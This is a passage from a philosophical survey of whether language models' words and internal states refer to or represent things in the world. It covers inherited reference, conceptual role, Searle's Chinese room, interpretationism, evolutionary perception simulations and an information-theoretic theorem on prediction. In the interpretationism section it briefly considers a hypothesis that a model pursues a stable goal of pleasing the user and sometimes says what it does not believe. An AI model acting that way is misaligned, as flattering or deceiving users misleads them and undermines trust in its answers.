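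Putnam might not have accepted this. In the same book, he considered a machine that converses well but has no sense organs or limbs, and held that it no more refers to apples than the ant depicts Churchill. He thought the fact that its designers had seen apples was too weak a connection, partly because the machine would talk in the same way if apples ceased to exist. A language model has a much richer connection with apples, through what people have written about them. And a prisoner who hadn't heard that apples were extinct would also talk in the same way, but would still be referring to apples. But Putnam was right that the machine does nothing to maintain the connection between the word and the fruit.

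### Whether a speaker has to intend to refer

Kripke thought that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Without this requirement, a man who named his dog after Fidel Castro would refer to the politician whenever he called the dog. It is unclear whether a language model has any such intention, and Gary Ostertag has criticized the externalist argument on this ground.

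Mandelkern and Linzen reject a demanding version of the requirement, under which a speaker refers to whoever fits their beliefs. Luke intends to talk about the person who proved that arithmetic is incomplete, but the name he uses still refers to Peano. Kripke's requirement is weaker, since Luke could meet it just by intending to use the name as others do.

Millière and Buckner describe two replies to the objection that language models can't inherit reference because they don't intend to use words as earlier speakers did. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design substitutes for this intention, since developers build it to continue existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp thinks we can drop the requirement of an intention, because people, including children, can pass on a name by mechanical repetition.

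Names that a model invents are harder to explain, because they have no earlier use from which to inherit their reference. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald discuss models that draw pictures with typed characters and name the parts. They suggest that we can credit a model with beliefs and intentions if doing so best explains its behaviour. Pepp suggests a simpler ability to have a particular thing in mind. Both proposals seem to require the model to have internal states about the thing it names, and inherited reference was supposed to make such states unnecessary.

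### Words that refer without internal states that do

Grindrod thinks language and mental states need different theories of content. A theory of mental content has to explain how a state can be about something even if no language exists. A theory of linguistic content can start from a language that people already use, and only has to explain what it takes to use it meaningfully.

Grindrod argues that a model with only pretraining fails the usual tests for mental content. It would learn to predict an artificial language just as well if none of the words stood for anything, so the prediction task does not seem to give the model's states a function concerning the world. But the same model can pass a test for linguistic content.

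One such test comes from Gareth Evans, who held that each name belongs to a practice in which a community associates a body of information with the thing named. Producers can recognise the thing and add information about it, while consumers rely on what producers have passed on. We are all consumers of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod regards a language model as a consumer of every name it uses, because it can store the information but cannot check it. As evidence, Grindrod cites studies in which models did fairly well at classifying names as those of people, places or organisations. Grindrod's version leaves out Evans's requirement that a speaker intend to take part in the practice.

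Millikan's theory of language provides another test. She thinks words survive because they serve speakers and hearers, much as hearts survive because they pump blood. On her view, a new use of a word has its usual meaning if the word's past usefulness helps explain why someone produced it again. Past usefulness doesn't explain the shape of the ant's line. Grindrod argues that it does help explain a language model's output, since pretraining makes the model sensitive to the circumstances in which people found the word useful. A program that chose each word by looking only at the previous one would be sensitive to very little about those circumstances.

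Søgaard (2025) objects in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* that if a connection with human text is enough for understanding, then a model that has learned only to put capital letters after full stops understands language. The objection works against anyone who makes that claim about understanding. But Mandelkern and Linzen claim only that a model's words can refer, and Grindrod's tests require the model to do more with those words than copy a few surface patterns.

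If Grindrod is right, "dog" in a chatbot's answer can refer to dogs even if the dog pattern inside the chatbot does not. People have used the word for centuries, but the pattern first appeared when developers trained this model, and nobody passed it on. The model might therefore resemble a clerk who copies a letter about dogs without thinking about dogs, because they can't read the language. A model might also have a state about something that no word stands for.

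### Meaning as conceptual role

In another reply to Bender and Koller, *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that a concept gets its meaning from its role, meaning its relations to other concepts. The role of "dog" presumably includes that dogs are animals and that puppies grow into them. On this view, we can find out whether a model has meanings only by examining how its internal states relate to one another, not by looking at its training data or objective.

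They point out that we understand "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" although it is hard to say what, if anything, these terms refer to. Text provides plenty of evidence about how such concepts are related, so an octopus might learn a good deal about what "bear" means without meeting a bear.

But roles do not seem to determine what a concept refers to. The man on Earth and his double on Putnam's planet could connect "water" with rain, thirst and rivers in the same way and still mean different liquids. Newman's objection to Russell raises a similar difficulty, because if we know only how some states are related, we can pair them with many different sets of things.

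The examples without clear referents don't remove the difficulty. We understand "perpetual motion machine" partly because we understand "motion" and "machine", which apply to real things. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) says that even inferentialism, which explains a sentence's meaning by what it follows from and what follows from it, needs some contact with the world. For example, when someone points and says "This is a cat", the sentence connects an experience with further things they may say or do.

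Ned Block, who developed a well-known version of the role theory, counted a concept's connections with perception and action as part of its role. A model with neither kind of connection would then lack part of the role that "dog" has for us. Millière and Buckner mention a further problem. If all of a concept's relations contribute to its meaning, any new belief threatens to change the meanings of all our concepts. If someone learned that dogs can see blue, their word "dog" would no longer mean quite the same thing.

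Piantadosi and Hill claim only that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning, and these objections do not refute that claim. But the dog pattern's role alone does not explain why it should be about dogs.

### Søgaard's five positions

Søgaard classifies views about language models by whether they allow two kinds of meaning. Inferential meaning consists of relations among pieces of text, and referential meaning consists of relations between words and things.

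| Position | Inferential meaning | Referential meaning | Some of its defenders, according to Søgaard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Searle; Bender and Koller |
| 2 | Yes | No | Piantadosi and Hill |
| 3 | Yes | Yes, because the model's internal structure matches other representations | Ellie Pavlick; Søgaard's earlier work |
| 4 | Yes | Yes, through chains of use | Mandelkern and Linzen |
| 5 | Yes | Only in chatbots, through human feedback | Patrick Butlin; Coelho Mollo and Millière |

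The last row simplifies Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, since they also argue that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. Søgaard suspects that defenders of the first two positions mostly agree. It is hard to deny that models can draw inferences they did not memorise, and the remaining dispute is largely about whether to call this ability syntax.

Søgaard rejects the fifth position because of a case in which fine-tuning changes nothing. Developers fine-tune a copy of a language model for conversation, but none of its weights change. The fifth position implies that the copy's words refer and the original's do not. Søgaard considers this absurd, but an externalist need not, because two identical models trained on identical texts, one from Earth and the other from Putnam's other planet, would use "water" to refer to different liquids. Defenders of the fifth position still need to explain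 why feedback should matter when it doesn't change the model.

The fourth position has trouble explaining differences between models with the same history. Suppose two models start with different random weights and learn from the same text. Both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it connects slamming with doors and the other because it connects doors with Benny. The first seems to understand the sentence better, although the history of the words is the same for both.

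Søgaard prefers a sixth position, which accepts both internal structure and external history as sources of reference. Colour words might get their reference mainly from structure, and proper names mainly from chains of use. This position is reasonable, but the evidence for reference through structure is weak because it consists largely of matches between a model's vectors and other representations, such as those of an image network, whose own content needs explaining. Søgaard calls reference of this kind "weak", as distinct from reference to the world itself.

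The classification covers both words and internal states. Chains of use more plausibly explain what a model's words refer to, while structure more plausibly explains what its internal states represent. Someone could therefore accept the fourth position for the word "Peano" and the second for the activations that produce it.

### Referential profiles

For a book, it is enough to explain how the words refer, because an author has already chosen them. A language model produces new sentences, so something inside it has to select the right words. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) tries to explain how inherited reference could guide that selection.

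According to Rhee, speakers who associate "Paris" with different memories and facts can still talk about the same city because they distinguish it from other places, draw similar inferences about it and accept similar corrections. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities a referential profile, and thinks it is misleading to picture reference as a single link between a word and a thing. The name has one profile in a sentence about the capital of France and another in a sentence about Paris, Texas. A model has to select the right profile to continue the sentence well, and Rhee attributes some of its false statements to selecting the wrong one.

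The profiles enter the model through training. People's dealings with Paris affect what they write, and the texts affect the model's weights. At each step, the model gives every token v a score z, which it converts into a probability p(v). Training then changes the weights to reduce a loss L, whose slope with respect to each score is

∂L/∂z = p(v) − 1 for the token that came next, and p(v) for every other token.

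Suppose that after "The Louvre is in", a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6, "London" 0.3 and "Texas" 0.1, and the text continues with "Paris". The slopes of the loss with respect to the three words' scores are −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Training moves against the slope, so it tends to raise the score of "Paris" and lower the other two. Each example teaches the model a contrast between possible continuations, not just a link between two words. Training on many examples spreads these contrasts across the weights, so Rhee does not expect to find the profile of Paris in any one unit.

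Rhee claims only that a model may have a derivative form of reference, which comes from human practice and does not require human understanding. The profile guides the model whether or not anyone reads its output, so this is not quite derived content in the usual sense.

The proposal gives internal states a larger role than Mandelkern and Linzen's argument does, but it doesn't by itself show that these states are about things in the world. A model could have an equally detailed profile of Sherlock Holmes, distinguish him from his brother and accept corrections about his address. The profile of Paris is about a real city because some of the people who wrote about Paris had been there.

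## Views that deny machines content of their own

Theories that base content on information, selection, structure or inherited reference all allow, at least in principle, that a machine's internal state is about a dog. Sceptics have rejected this on different grounds. John Searle thought running a program could never supply what a brain does. Other philosophers think machines lack conscious experience, or a place in the social practices that give anything content. A recent argument appeals to what the makers of language models built them to do.

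### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) was responding to some researchers' claim that Roger Schank's programs, which answered questions about short stories, literally understood those stories. In one story, a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions this.

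Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined doing the program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room, and people outside give him three batches of Chinese writing. They also give him rules in English for handing symbols back, which pick out the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call what he hands back answers. He knows none of this. In time, his answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea that they concern hamburgers. Searle argued roughly as follows:

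1. The man in the room does everything that the program does.
2. He does not understand the story.
3. So running the program is not enough for understanding the story.
4. A computer running the program has nothing relevant that the man lacks.
5. So the computer does not understand the story either.

Searle held that a machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, and that brains are machines of this kind. He did not think that only living things could have minds. He took it as an empirical fact that brain processes produce intentionality, which leaves open which features of the brain matter and whether a computer chip could share them.

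The best-known objection, the systems reply, holds that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the system as a whole understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be part of him, and he still wouldn't understand a word.

This answer assumes that a man understands whatever any part of him understands. Parts often have properties that the whole lacks. For example, a man does not weigh 300 grams just because his heart does. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, compared the case to Jekyll and Hyde, who share a body. Hyde follows the rules without knowing Chinese. Jekyll is the process Hyde carries out, and he may understand Chinese if that process meets the other conditions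 for understanding.

Searle thought that the only reason to believe in this second understander was that it gave the right answers, and the dispute was over whether right answers are enough. He also found it absurd that a man and some bits of paper could together understand what the man could not. In an exchange with Searle in The New York Review of Books, Daniel Dennett described this as ridiculing the systems reply. Rules that could sustain a conversation would also be far more complicated than "bits of paper" suggests. Still, Searle was right that good answers don't prove understanding, though the system might understand even if the man doesn't, as his opponents rightly argued.

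A state can have content that its owner does not understand, so a machine's states may be about something even if nothing in Searle's Chinese room understands Chinese. Informational theories hold that a state's content depends on what causes the state, and teleosemantics holds that it depends on why the system has the state. Two machines could run the same program while their states have different causes and histories, so defenders of these theories can accept Searle's conclusion that running a program is not enough for content. To refute them, he would have to show that causes and history are not enough either, and the Chinese room example does not test this.

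### Content from conscious experience

Much of the appeal of Searle's story comes from imagining ourselves in the room, where the symbols mean nothing to us. This suggests that experience is what a computer lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) describes a theory on which one kind of aboutness is grounded in phenomenal consciousness, the subjective side of mental life, and all other aboutness derives at least partly from that kind. On this theory, a network without experience has no original content, regardless of how its states arose or what they correlate with.

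The theory seems to handle cases that are difficult for other theories. When you look at a dog, your brain state carries at least as much information about the light on your retina as about the dog, and a frog's history leaves room for dispute over whether its state is about food or small dark things. But your experience seems to be of an animal in front of you, not of a pattern on your retina, and a defender can say that this settles what the experience is about. However, a lifelike robot dog could produce exactly the same experience, so something else has to make your thought about dogs rather than about things that look like them.

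Unconscious belief is a more serious difficulty. You presumably believed a minute ago that grass is green, although you weren't thinking about grass. On the strong version of the theory, all intentionality is phenomenal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that relatively few philosophers hold this version, because there may not be enough experiences of the right kind to account for all such beliefs. The Brains Blog's *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* (2023) calls the whole approach a nonstarter because so much intentionality is unconscious.

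The weaker version of the view, which requires only that unconscious states get their content from conscious ones, does not by itself exclude language models. Your belief that grass is green might be about grass because it tends to produce a conscious thought that grass is green. But a language model's internal pattern for dogs also tends to produce conscious thoughts about dogs, in the people who read the model's answers. To exclude the model, a defender has to require that the belief and the conscious thought belong to the same mind. This restriction is natural, but it implies that a state that guides someone's hand without ever affecting their experience is about nothing.

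The theory does not deny content to machines as such. If an AI system were conscious, its experiences could have original content, and its other states could derive content from them. Even then, its dog pattern might not be about dogs, because the system's experiences might be of something else.

Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that consciousness would not give a language model meaning of its own. He imagines someone who carefully copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious and acts on purpose, but the signs mean nothing to them. The example shows that a conscious system could write about dogs without meaning anything by it, but not that the system would have no content at all. The copier still sees the shapes on the page and can be wrong about them, which is all the content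 that defenders of phenomenal intentionality need for their view.

### Hutto and Myin on minds without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin deny content even to most of what animals do. They belong to the enactivist tradition, which explains minds by how organisms act in their surroundings. Mann and Pain (2021) set out Hutto and Myin's argument and reply to it in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*.

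Hutto and Myin hold that covariation never amounts to content, and that a history of selection does not turn it into content. Tree rings covary with a tree's age, but they don't represent the tree as being any particular age. A frog's state may reliably occur when there are flies, make the frog snap, and exist because it has done both. This gives the state the function of guiding the frog's response to flies, but not the function of representing things, truly or falsely, as being a certain way. The frog is directed at the fly without representing it, and Hutto and Myin call this directedness "Ur-intentionality". On their view, content arises only with shared social practices in which people make claims about how things are.

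An example from the philosopher John Haugeland supports these views. A species of bird has come to avoid yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous butterflies around it are yellow. The birds' yellow-detector also responds to an unusual pattern of red and green stripes, so they reject edible butterflies with that pattern. Haugeland argued that we cannot say the whole species mistakes the stripes for yellow, because only the way the detector normally works could make yellow its target, and it normally responds to the stripes too.

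Mann and Pain reply that Millikan's theory starts with two systems that evolved together, one producing a signal and the other using it, rather than with a correlation to which a function is added. When a honeybee dances to show the others where food is, the watching bees fly off in a way that depends on the dance, and this use determines which place the dance should correspond to. The dance is false if the food is not there. Unlike a correlation, it can also be true by luck, as when a bee dances wrongly but happens to indicate a field of flowers, and its truth then helps explain why the others find food.

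On Millikan's theory, the state that stops Haugeland's birds from attacking a butterfly is presumably about poison, because avoiding butterflies helped earlier birds only when the butterflies were poisonous. The state is then wrong about the striped butterflies, and the whole species makes this mistake. Haugeland is still right that the birds don't mistake the stripes for yellow.

Mann and Pain worry that Millikan's dispute with Hutto and Myin may be merely verbal. Both sides agree on how the frog's eye and tongue work together and that the mechanism can fail to perform its function, but only Millikan calls the frog's state false when there is no fly. Their substantive disagreement is about whether content must present a thing in a particular way, as when someone thinks of a star as the Pole Star and not as a ball of gas. Hutto and Myin think it must, and biological functions don't seem fine-grained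 enough for this. Millikan denies that it must.

Cojocariu thinks a language model does not gain content in the way people do, even though it learns from the products of a social practice. On his account, organisms first connect with the world by doing things such as feeding and fleeing, and language coordinates with this connection without creating it. A model selected for producing adequate language is connected to the world only through the people who rate its answers. He concludes that no test in language could distinguish a model with a connection of its own from one that was merely very good with words.

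Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, also locates meaning in human practices. Only people enforce standards of correctness in a conversation with a language model, and only people are accountable for what follows. What an answer counts for in practice depends on what people do with it. Fenoglio thinks this holds however capable the model is, because taking part in such a practice depends on standing, not ability. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system that standing.

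Fenoglio's account is plausible for commitments such as promises and assertions. But a dog has no such standing either, and many people think it can represent where its food is. The account implies that a model's internal states are about nothing only if we add Hutto and Myin's claim that all content depends on social practices. Millikan's example of bees is a reason to doubt that claim.

### Ruyant on what language models are models of

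Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, compares language models with maps and scientific models, which help people learn about something else. He concludes that norms of appropriate use determine what such a model represents, whether those norms come from its makers, from institutions or from established practice. Resemblance alone can't determine it, because an inaccurate map of Lisbon is still a map of Lisbon. The user's intentions can't either, because someone who uses that map to find their way around Brussels is misusing it.

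The makers of language models filter the training text to remove duplicated passages, insults, sexual content, and passages that differ too much from trusted sources such as Wikipedia. They then fine-tune the model to be a helpful assistant. Ruyant infers that the model represents a class of text that its makers consider appropriate. On this view, if someone enters "Venus is a" and the model produces "planet", the output represents an English word, not a kind of astronomical object. A conversation with a chatbot is a fiction about how such a conversation would go, though a user can make the text real by, for example, sending it as an email.

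He gives three reasons for thinking that a language model does not represent the world directly, and allows that they are debatable:

- **Tokens:** Many tokens are not meaningful units. Some models divide "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", and these are parts of a word, not parts of anything the word stands for.
- **Training data:** Developers train the models on texts. If they had wanted a model of the world, they would have used data about the world.
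- **Name:** The makers call them language models.

The first reason counts against treating every token as a representation of something in the world, but the word "dog" stands for dogs even though a printed "d" isn't part of a dog. If the second reason were sound, a model of past temperatures that climate scientists built from tree rings would represent wood, but it represents temperatures. The third is weak because makers also advertise their models as sources of information. Ruyant thinks vendors promote misuse when they encourage people to treat chatbots as agents. But if a maker's choice of name is evidence about the norms, it is hard to see why its advertising isn't.

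His conclusion also concerns content that depends on makers and users. He accepts evidence that parts of some language models match the grammatical structure of the sentences they process, but he asks what people may properly use the whole model to learn about. People chatting with a model don't use the dog pattern as a map, so norms of use do not settle whether the pattern has content without an interpreter.

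### Interpretationism

All these sceptics distinguish content that a system really has from content that people only attribute to it. Dennett's interpretationism rejects this distinction. On this view, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them predicts its behaviour well. Someone playing against a chess program can predict that it will move its queen by assuming that it wants to win and believes the queen is in danger, and they can predict a human opponent's move in the same way. Searle would say that only the human has the belief, but interpretationists think there is no further fact about the human that would make this true.

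Interpretationism defines beliefs and desires in terms of each other. A desire is a tendency to bring something about if one's beliefs are true, and a belief is a tendency to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. Interpretationism therefore applies first to whole systems. A chatbot could count as believing that dogs see blue without this implying that any particular activation pattern is about dogs.

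A common objection to interpretationism is that it ascribes beliefs to far too many things. We could predict that a stone will roll downhill by saying that it wants to reach the bottom. Interpretationists can reply that we can predict more, and more simply, from the stone's weight and the slope. McCarthy similarly thought that we should ascribe beliefs only where this is the best way to express what someone knows about a system. But the best way depends on who is making the prediction. A child may need to think of a thermostat as having beliefs, while an engineer doesn't. If the thermostat has beliefs for the child but not for the engineer, those beliefs seem to come from the child rather than the thermostat.

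Language models are a harder case than thermostats because even the engineers who build them usually cannot predict their answers from the weights. In the 2026 version of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider how well we can predict what these models do by attributing beliefs and desires to them. In one experiment with a game about dividing money, GPT-4 asked for less as the responder if it had already played the proposer, much as if it had learned from the other side's position. Programs that use a language model to write software now make plans, run tests and revise the plans when something fails.

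However, a small change in the wording of a question can change a model's behaviour considerably, which makes it hard to find a single set of goals that explains the behaviour. The two authors consider this instability the most serious threat to crediting models with beliefs. One answer is that each conversation involves a different agent with its own goals. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says what it doesn't believe. The two authors regard neither answer as established. The second also shows how flexible interpretation can be, since almost any inconsistency can be explained away as lying.

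### Goldstein and Levinstein's five conditions

Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident that language models have internal representations than that they have beliefs. They take five conditions for representation from the main theories and argue that models meet all five. They leave out theories based on experience because it is hard to say whether an AI system could have the required experience.

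| Condition | Source | Some of their evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states carry information about the world | Informational theories | Probes worked out the position in a board game from a model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7% |
| These states cause behaviour | Fodor | When researchers changed the activations, the model's moves changed as expected |
| The states take part in something like ordinary reasoning | Fodor | In deciding whether an object was a mop, GPT-4 gave more weight to its structure and use than to anyone's purpose, as people do |
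| Relations among states match relations in the world | Structural theories | After examples of north and east on a grid, GPT-3 could identify south and west |
| A process of selection produced the states | Teleosemantics | Training keeps weights that reduce error |

Unlike genetic mutation, training does not make changes at random, but the paper argues that this difference does not matter because either process gives a system something to succeed or fail at. The paper also mentions results that count against its view. For example, some models that have learned that A is B cannot answer questions that require knowing that B is A.

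The list of conditions makes it hard to maintain that a model's states represent nothing. It is weaker support for the claim that they represent objects in the world, such as dogs, because a state can meet most of these conditions with respect to text. The state may carry information about words, help to produce more words, and have survived training because it helped. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that what the models represent in the world is still an open question. They also concede that the rules of a board game are much like a grammar, with legal moves in place of well-formed sentences.

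They then answer three sceptical challenges. The first is that a model's words have no connection with the world because the model has no senses. They reply that a causal chain runs from cats to texts about cats to the model's states. They also argue that a state can sometimes represent a thing that didn't cause it. A barometer's reading can represent a coming storm, although the storm doesn't cause the reading and falling air pressure causes both. A capable enough system could also form hypotheses about whatever produced its text, as scientists do about things too small to see. They reach no firm verdict on Bender and Koller's octopus, since the story doesn't specify what goes on inside it. The challenge would not apply to models that also take images.

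The second challenge is that models are "stochastic parrots" that only reproduce patterns in text. The paper answers that human learning also relies on statistical patterns. It adds that representing the world could help a model predict text, which Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest.

The third view is that models have only memorised their answers. Researchers trained a small network to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. At first, it got every training example right but did badly on new ones, as one would expect from memorisation. After much more training, it did well on both. The researchers found that it had developed a method equivalent to adding angles around a circle, and had then lost the parts that stored individual answers. This refutes the claim that networks can only memorise, but it doesn't show how much of what a large language model does is memorised.

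### Does a thermostat represent temperature?

If a thermostat meets the same conditions, they may be too easy to meet. Many thermostats contain a strip of two metals that bends as it warms and switches off the furnace when it bends far enough. The bend carries information about temperature and controls the furnace. Its structure also matches that of temperature in a simple way, since a greater bend goes with a higher temperature. Manufacturers use such strips because they respond to temperature in this way.

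A thermostat can apparently be wrong too. McCarthy imagined telling a child that holding a candle under a thermostat would fool it into thinking the room was too hot. Suppose the room is at 15 degrees, the thermostat is set to 20, and the candle heats the thermostat's metal strip to 30, so the furnace shuts off. The bend in the strip is correct if it represents the temperature of the strip, but wrong by 15 degrees if it represents the temperature of the room. The thermostat's purpose is to control the temperature of the room, which favours the reading on which the bend is wrong.

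Searle thought that we attribute purposes and perceptions to tools only metaphorically, because tools serve our own purposes. This is partly right, since a thermostat's metal strip has its function only because of what people want. But our bodies also contain mechanisms that respond to temperature, and nobody designed them. If selection and correlation are enough for content, a cell that helps keep the body at 37 degrees has original content, even if the metal strip has only derived content. Searle's remark about tools therefore doesn't answer the objection when it is raised about such cells.

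One can accept that something as simple as a thermostat represents temperature. This is strange only if representing something requires understanding or believing it, which most theories of content deny. McCarthy compared thermostats with the numbers 0 and 1, which belong in the number system although nobody would need a number system just to count one thing. A stricter theorist can object that we can explain everything the thermostat does by saying that the strip bends and breaks a circuit, just as Chisholm could describe a cash register without saying that it knows any arithmetic. Talk of content adds only a standard for calling the result a mistake.

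Goldstein and Levinstein similarly concede that robot vacuum cleaners may satisfy some of their conditions to a degree, but they think language models satisfy them to a much higher degree. They are probably right, but the concession makes the claim that a language model has representations less impressive than it sounds. A more demanding definition could require a state to contribute to many different tasks in combination with other states. The bend in the strip only controls the furnace, whereas the dog pattern in a language model may help it answer a question about diet, translate a letter or continue a story.

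## What learning to predict signals preserves about their causes

An internal state used for many tasks may have to track the world more closely than one used for a single task. Cognitive scientists have tested this in simulated evolution. They rewarded artificial perceivers for useful choices, then checked which differences in their surroundings the survivors could still perceive. A theorem from 2026 answers a similar question about language models, for which each stretch of text is a new prediction task.

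### Perceivers selected for one task

Male jewel beetles look for the glossy, dimpled brown wing-cases of females. When people began throwing away beer bottles that were glossy, dimpled and the same shade of brown, the males swarmed over the bottles and ignored the females. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash, in *The interface theory of perception* (2015), claim that human perception is also a set of useful tricks. They compare it to a computer desktop. The icon for a text file may be blue, rectangular and in the top right corner, but the file itself has none of these properties. On their view, physical objects correspond to the icons, and space and time correspond to the desktop.

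Their main evidence comes from games in which simulated perceivers compete for territories. Each territory contains between 0 and 100 units of a resource, such as water. The payoff is highest near 50 units and falls on both sides, since too little or too much water kills an animal. Perceivers see only one of four colours, not the quantity. A perceiver tuned to the truth sees red for 0 to 25 units, yellow for 25 to 50, green for 50 to 75 and blue for 75 to 100. A perceiver tuned to payoffs sees blue for quantities near 50, green for those a little further away on either side, and red for those near 0 or 100.

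Suppose one territory has 45 units and another has 30. The truth-tuned perceiver sees both as yellow and has to guess, while the payoff-tuned one can see that the first is better. Perceivers with higher payoffs leave more offspring, so each type's share of the population grows if it does better than average. In simulations of many versions of this game, the payoff-tuned perceivers routinely drove the truth-tuned ones to extinction. The exception was when more of the resource was always better, or always worse, because the two kinds of perceiver then see much the same thing. Hoffman, Singh and Mark report in *Does Evolution Favor True Perceptions?* that simulations in which perception itself evolves can have the same outcome.

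Seeing less can also be an advantage because seeing takes time and energy. Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, analyse a game with three territories, each holding up to 100 units of food. One type of player sees the exact quantities. The other sees only a colour, green if a territory has more than a threshold amount and red otherwise, but it chooses first because it has less to take in. With the best threshold, about 58 units, it can expect about 70 units of food. A player who saw the exact quantities and also chose first could expect only about 75, so the little extra time or energy needed to see more can cancel the benefit. But this game is less radical than the one with four colours, because green still always means more food than red.

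A payoff-tuned perceiver still gets information about the world. When it sees blue, the territory contains about 50 units. Its colours are signs in Helmholtz's sense, because like quantities produce like colours. But they don't preserve the order of the quantities, since it sees 20 units and 80 units as the same colour. The games therefore show that selection need not preserve the structure of a quantity. They do not by themselves support the much stronger conclusion that space and objects are only icons.

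### Many tasks and one way of seeing

Animals usually need the same information for more than one purpose. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, imagine a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water and whose best food lives in fresh water. If the frog sees only whether a pool is good for eggs, very salty pools and fresh pools look the same to it, and it will often look for food in the wrong place. If its perception could change with its goals, it could see pools one way when laying eggs and another way when hungry. But many psychologists think goals have little effect on how things look. People who know that the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equally long still see one as longer.

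Berke and colleagues built both features into a simulation based on the earlier ones:

1. There are 11 possible quantities of a resource, and a perceiver sees each quantity as either red or green. Its colour scheme is fixed for life.
2. In each of 100 rounds, the perceiver chooses among 2 to 11 quantities. It knows the payoffs for that round's task, works out which colour is worth more on average, and picks something of that colour.
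3. The population has 1,000 perceivers, and those with higher total payoffs tend to have more offspring. Offspring inherit the colour scheme, except that each of its 11 colours has a 0.1% chance of switching.
4. After 1,500 generations, the researchers check whether the most common scheme keeps the quantities in order, with one colour for everything below some cut-off and the other for everything above it.

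Only about 1% of the possible colour schemes keep the order, so almost none of the schemes in the starting populations did. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each number of tasks. With one task, an order-preserving scheme won in 8% of them, mostly because the best quantities happened to lie towards one end. It won in 12% with five tasks, in most with 200, and in 97% with 2,000.

Perception may follow the truth with fewer tasks than the hundreds these simulations required, because many of the randomly chosen tasks were nearly the same. In further simulations with only two tasks, the researchers varied how much the tasks' payoffs overlapped. Order-preserving schemes won about 10% of the time when the payoffs overlapped almost completely, 91% of the time when they overlapped by half, and every time when they overlapped by only a tenth.

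The result depends on perception staying the same from task to task, which some psychologists dispute. It also requires that similar quantities have similar payoffs, and that the perceiver has too few separate dimensions of perception to devote one to each task. The simulations show that Hoffman's result depends on having a single task, or several very similar ones. But Berke and colleagues go too far in concluding that people perceive the world as it is, because the winners in their simulations see only whether there is more or less of something.

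### What prediction must keep apart

A language model also uses one fixed system for many tasks, because after training it applies the same weights to every text. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, treats each context, meaning the text so far, as a separate task, and asks which differences in the world a model has to preserve to predict the next token as well as possible. The theorem uses three definitions:

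- A world state w is one way things might be, out of a finite number, and each state has a certain probability.
- For each state w and context c, there is a probability P(y | c, w) that the next token is y. This is how the world affects the text.
- An encoding gives each state a code. If two states get the same code, the encoding has merged them, and a predictor that has only the code and the context cannot tell them apart.

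The loss for a prediction is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the token that came next. A confident prediction that turns out wrong therefore has a large loss. Write W for the actual world state, X for its code, C for the context and Y for the next token. The lowest average loss that any predictor can reach with a given encoding is

L* = H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X).

The first term is the uncertainty about the next token that would remain even if one knew the state of the world. The second is a penalty for merging states into one code. It measures how much more one could learn about the next token from the actual state after already knowing the context and the code. The penalty is zero if and only if, in every context in the training text, all states that share a code give each possible next token the same probability.

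Suppose there are two equally likely states, one with a storm approaching the coast and one without. After "Tomorrow we expect", the next word is "rain" with probability 0.8 if there is a storm and 0.2 if there isn't, and otherwise it is "sun". A predictor that keeps the states apart gives "rain" the right probability in each case. Its average loss is

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits.

If the encoding merges the states, the predictor does best by giving "rain" a probability of 0.5 every time, which is the average across the states. Its loss is then 1 bit, about 0.28 bits more than if the encoding kept the states separate.

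Now suppose that storms can come from the west or the south, and that forecasts never include the direction. There are then three states, which we again assume are equally likely. The last column of the table gives the entropy of the code, which Dalla Riva uses to measure how complex the encoding is.

| States the encoding merges | Average loss | Penalty | Entropy of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 bits | 0 | 1.58 bits |
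| West storm and south storm | 0.72 bits | 0 | 0.92 bits |
| West storm and no storm | 0.91 bits | 0.19 bits | 0.92 bits |
| All three | 0.97 bits | 0.25 bits | 0 |

Merging the two kinds of storm carries no penalty and makes the code simpler. Dalla Riva proves more generally that, of all the encodings with no penalty, the simplest merges exactly those states that the training text never distinguishes. Two models that both reach this optimum must therefore keep the same states apart. This is only a weak form of convergence, because the distances between activation vectors in one model could still be quite different from those in the other.

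### Opinions, and liquids with the same name

The theorem gives a reason to expect that a good enough predictor of text will preserve many facts about the world. If storms affect what people write, a model that ignores them will make worse predictions. But the model has to distinguish whichever states affect the text, and Dalla Riva includes cultural and informational states as well as physical ones. What a forecaster writes depends directly on what the forecaster expects. If two days have the same forecast and only one turns out wet, a model predicting the forecast can treat them as the same without losing accuracy. The data-processing inequality produces the same bias toward nearer causes in informational theories.

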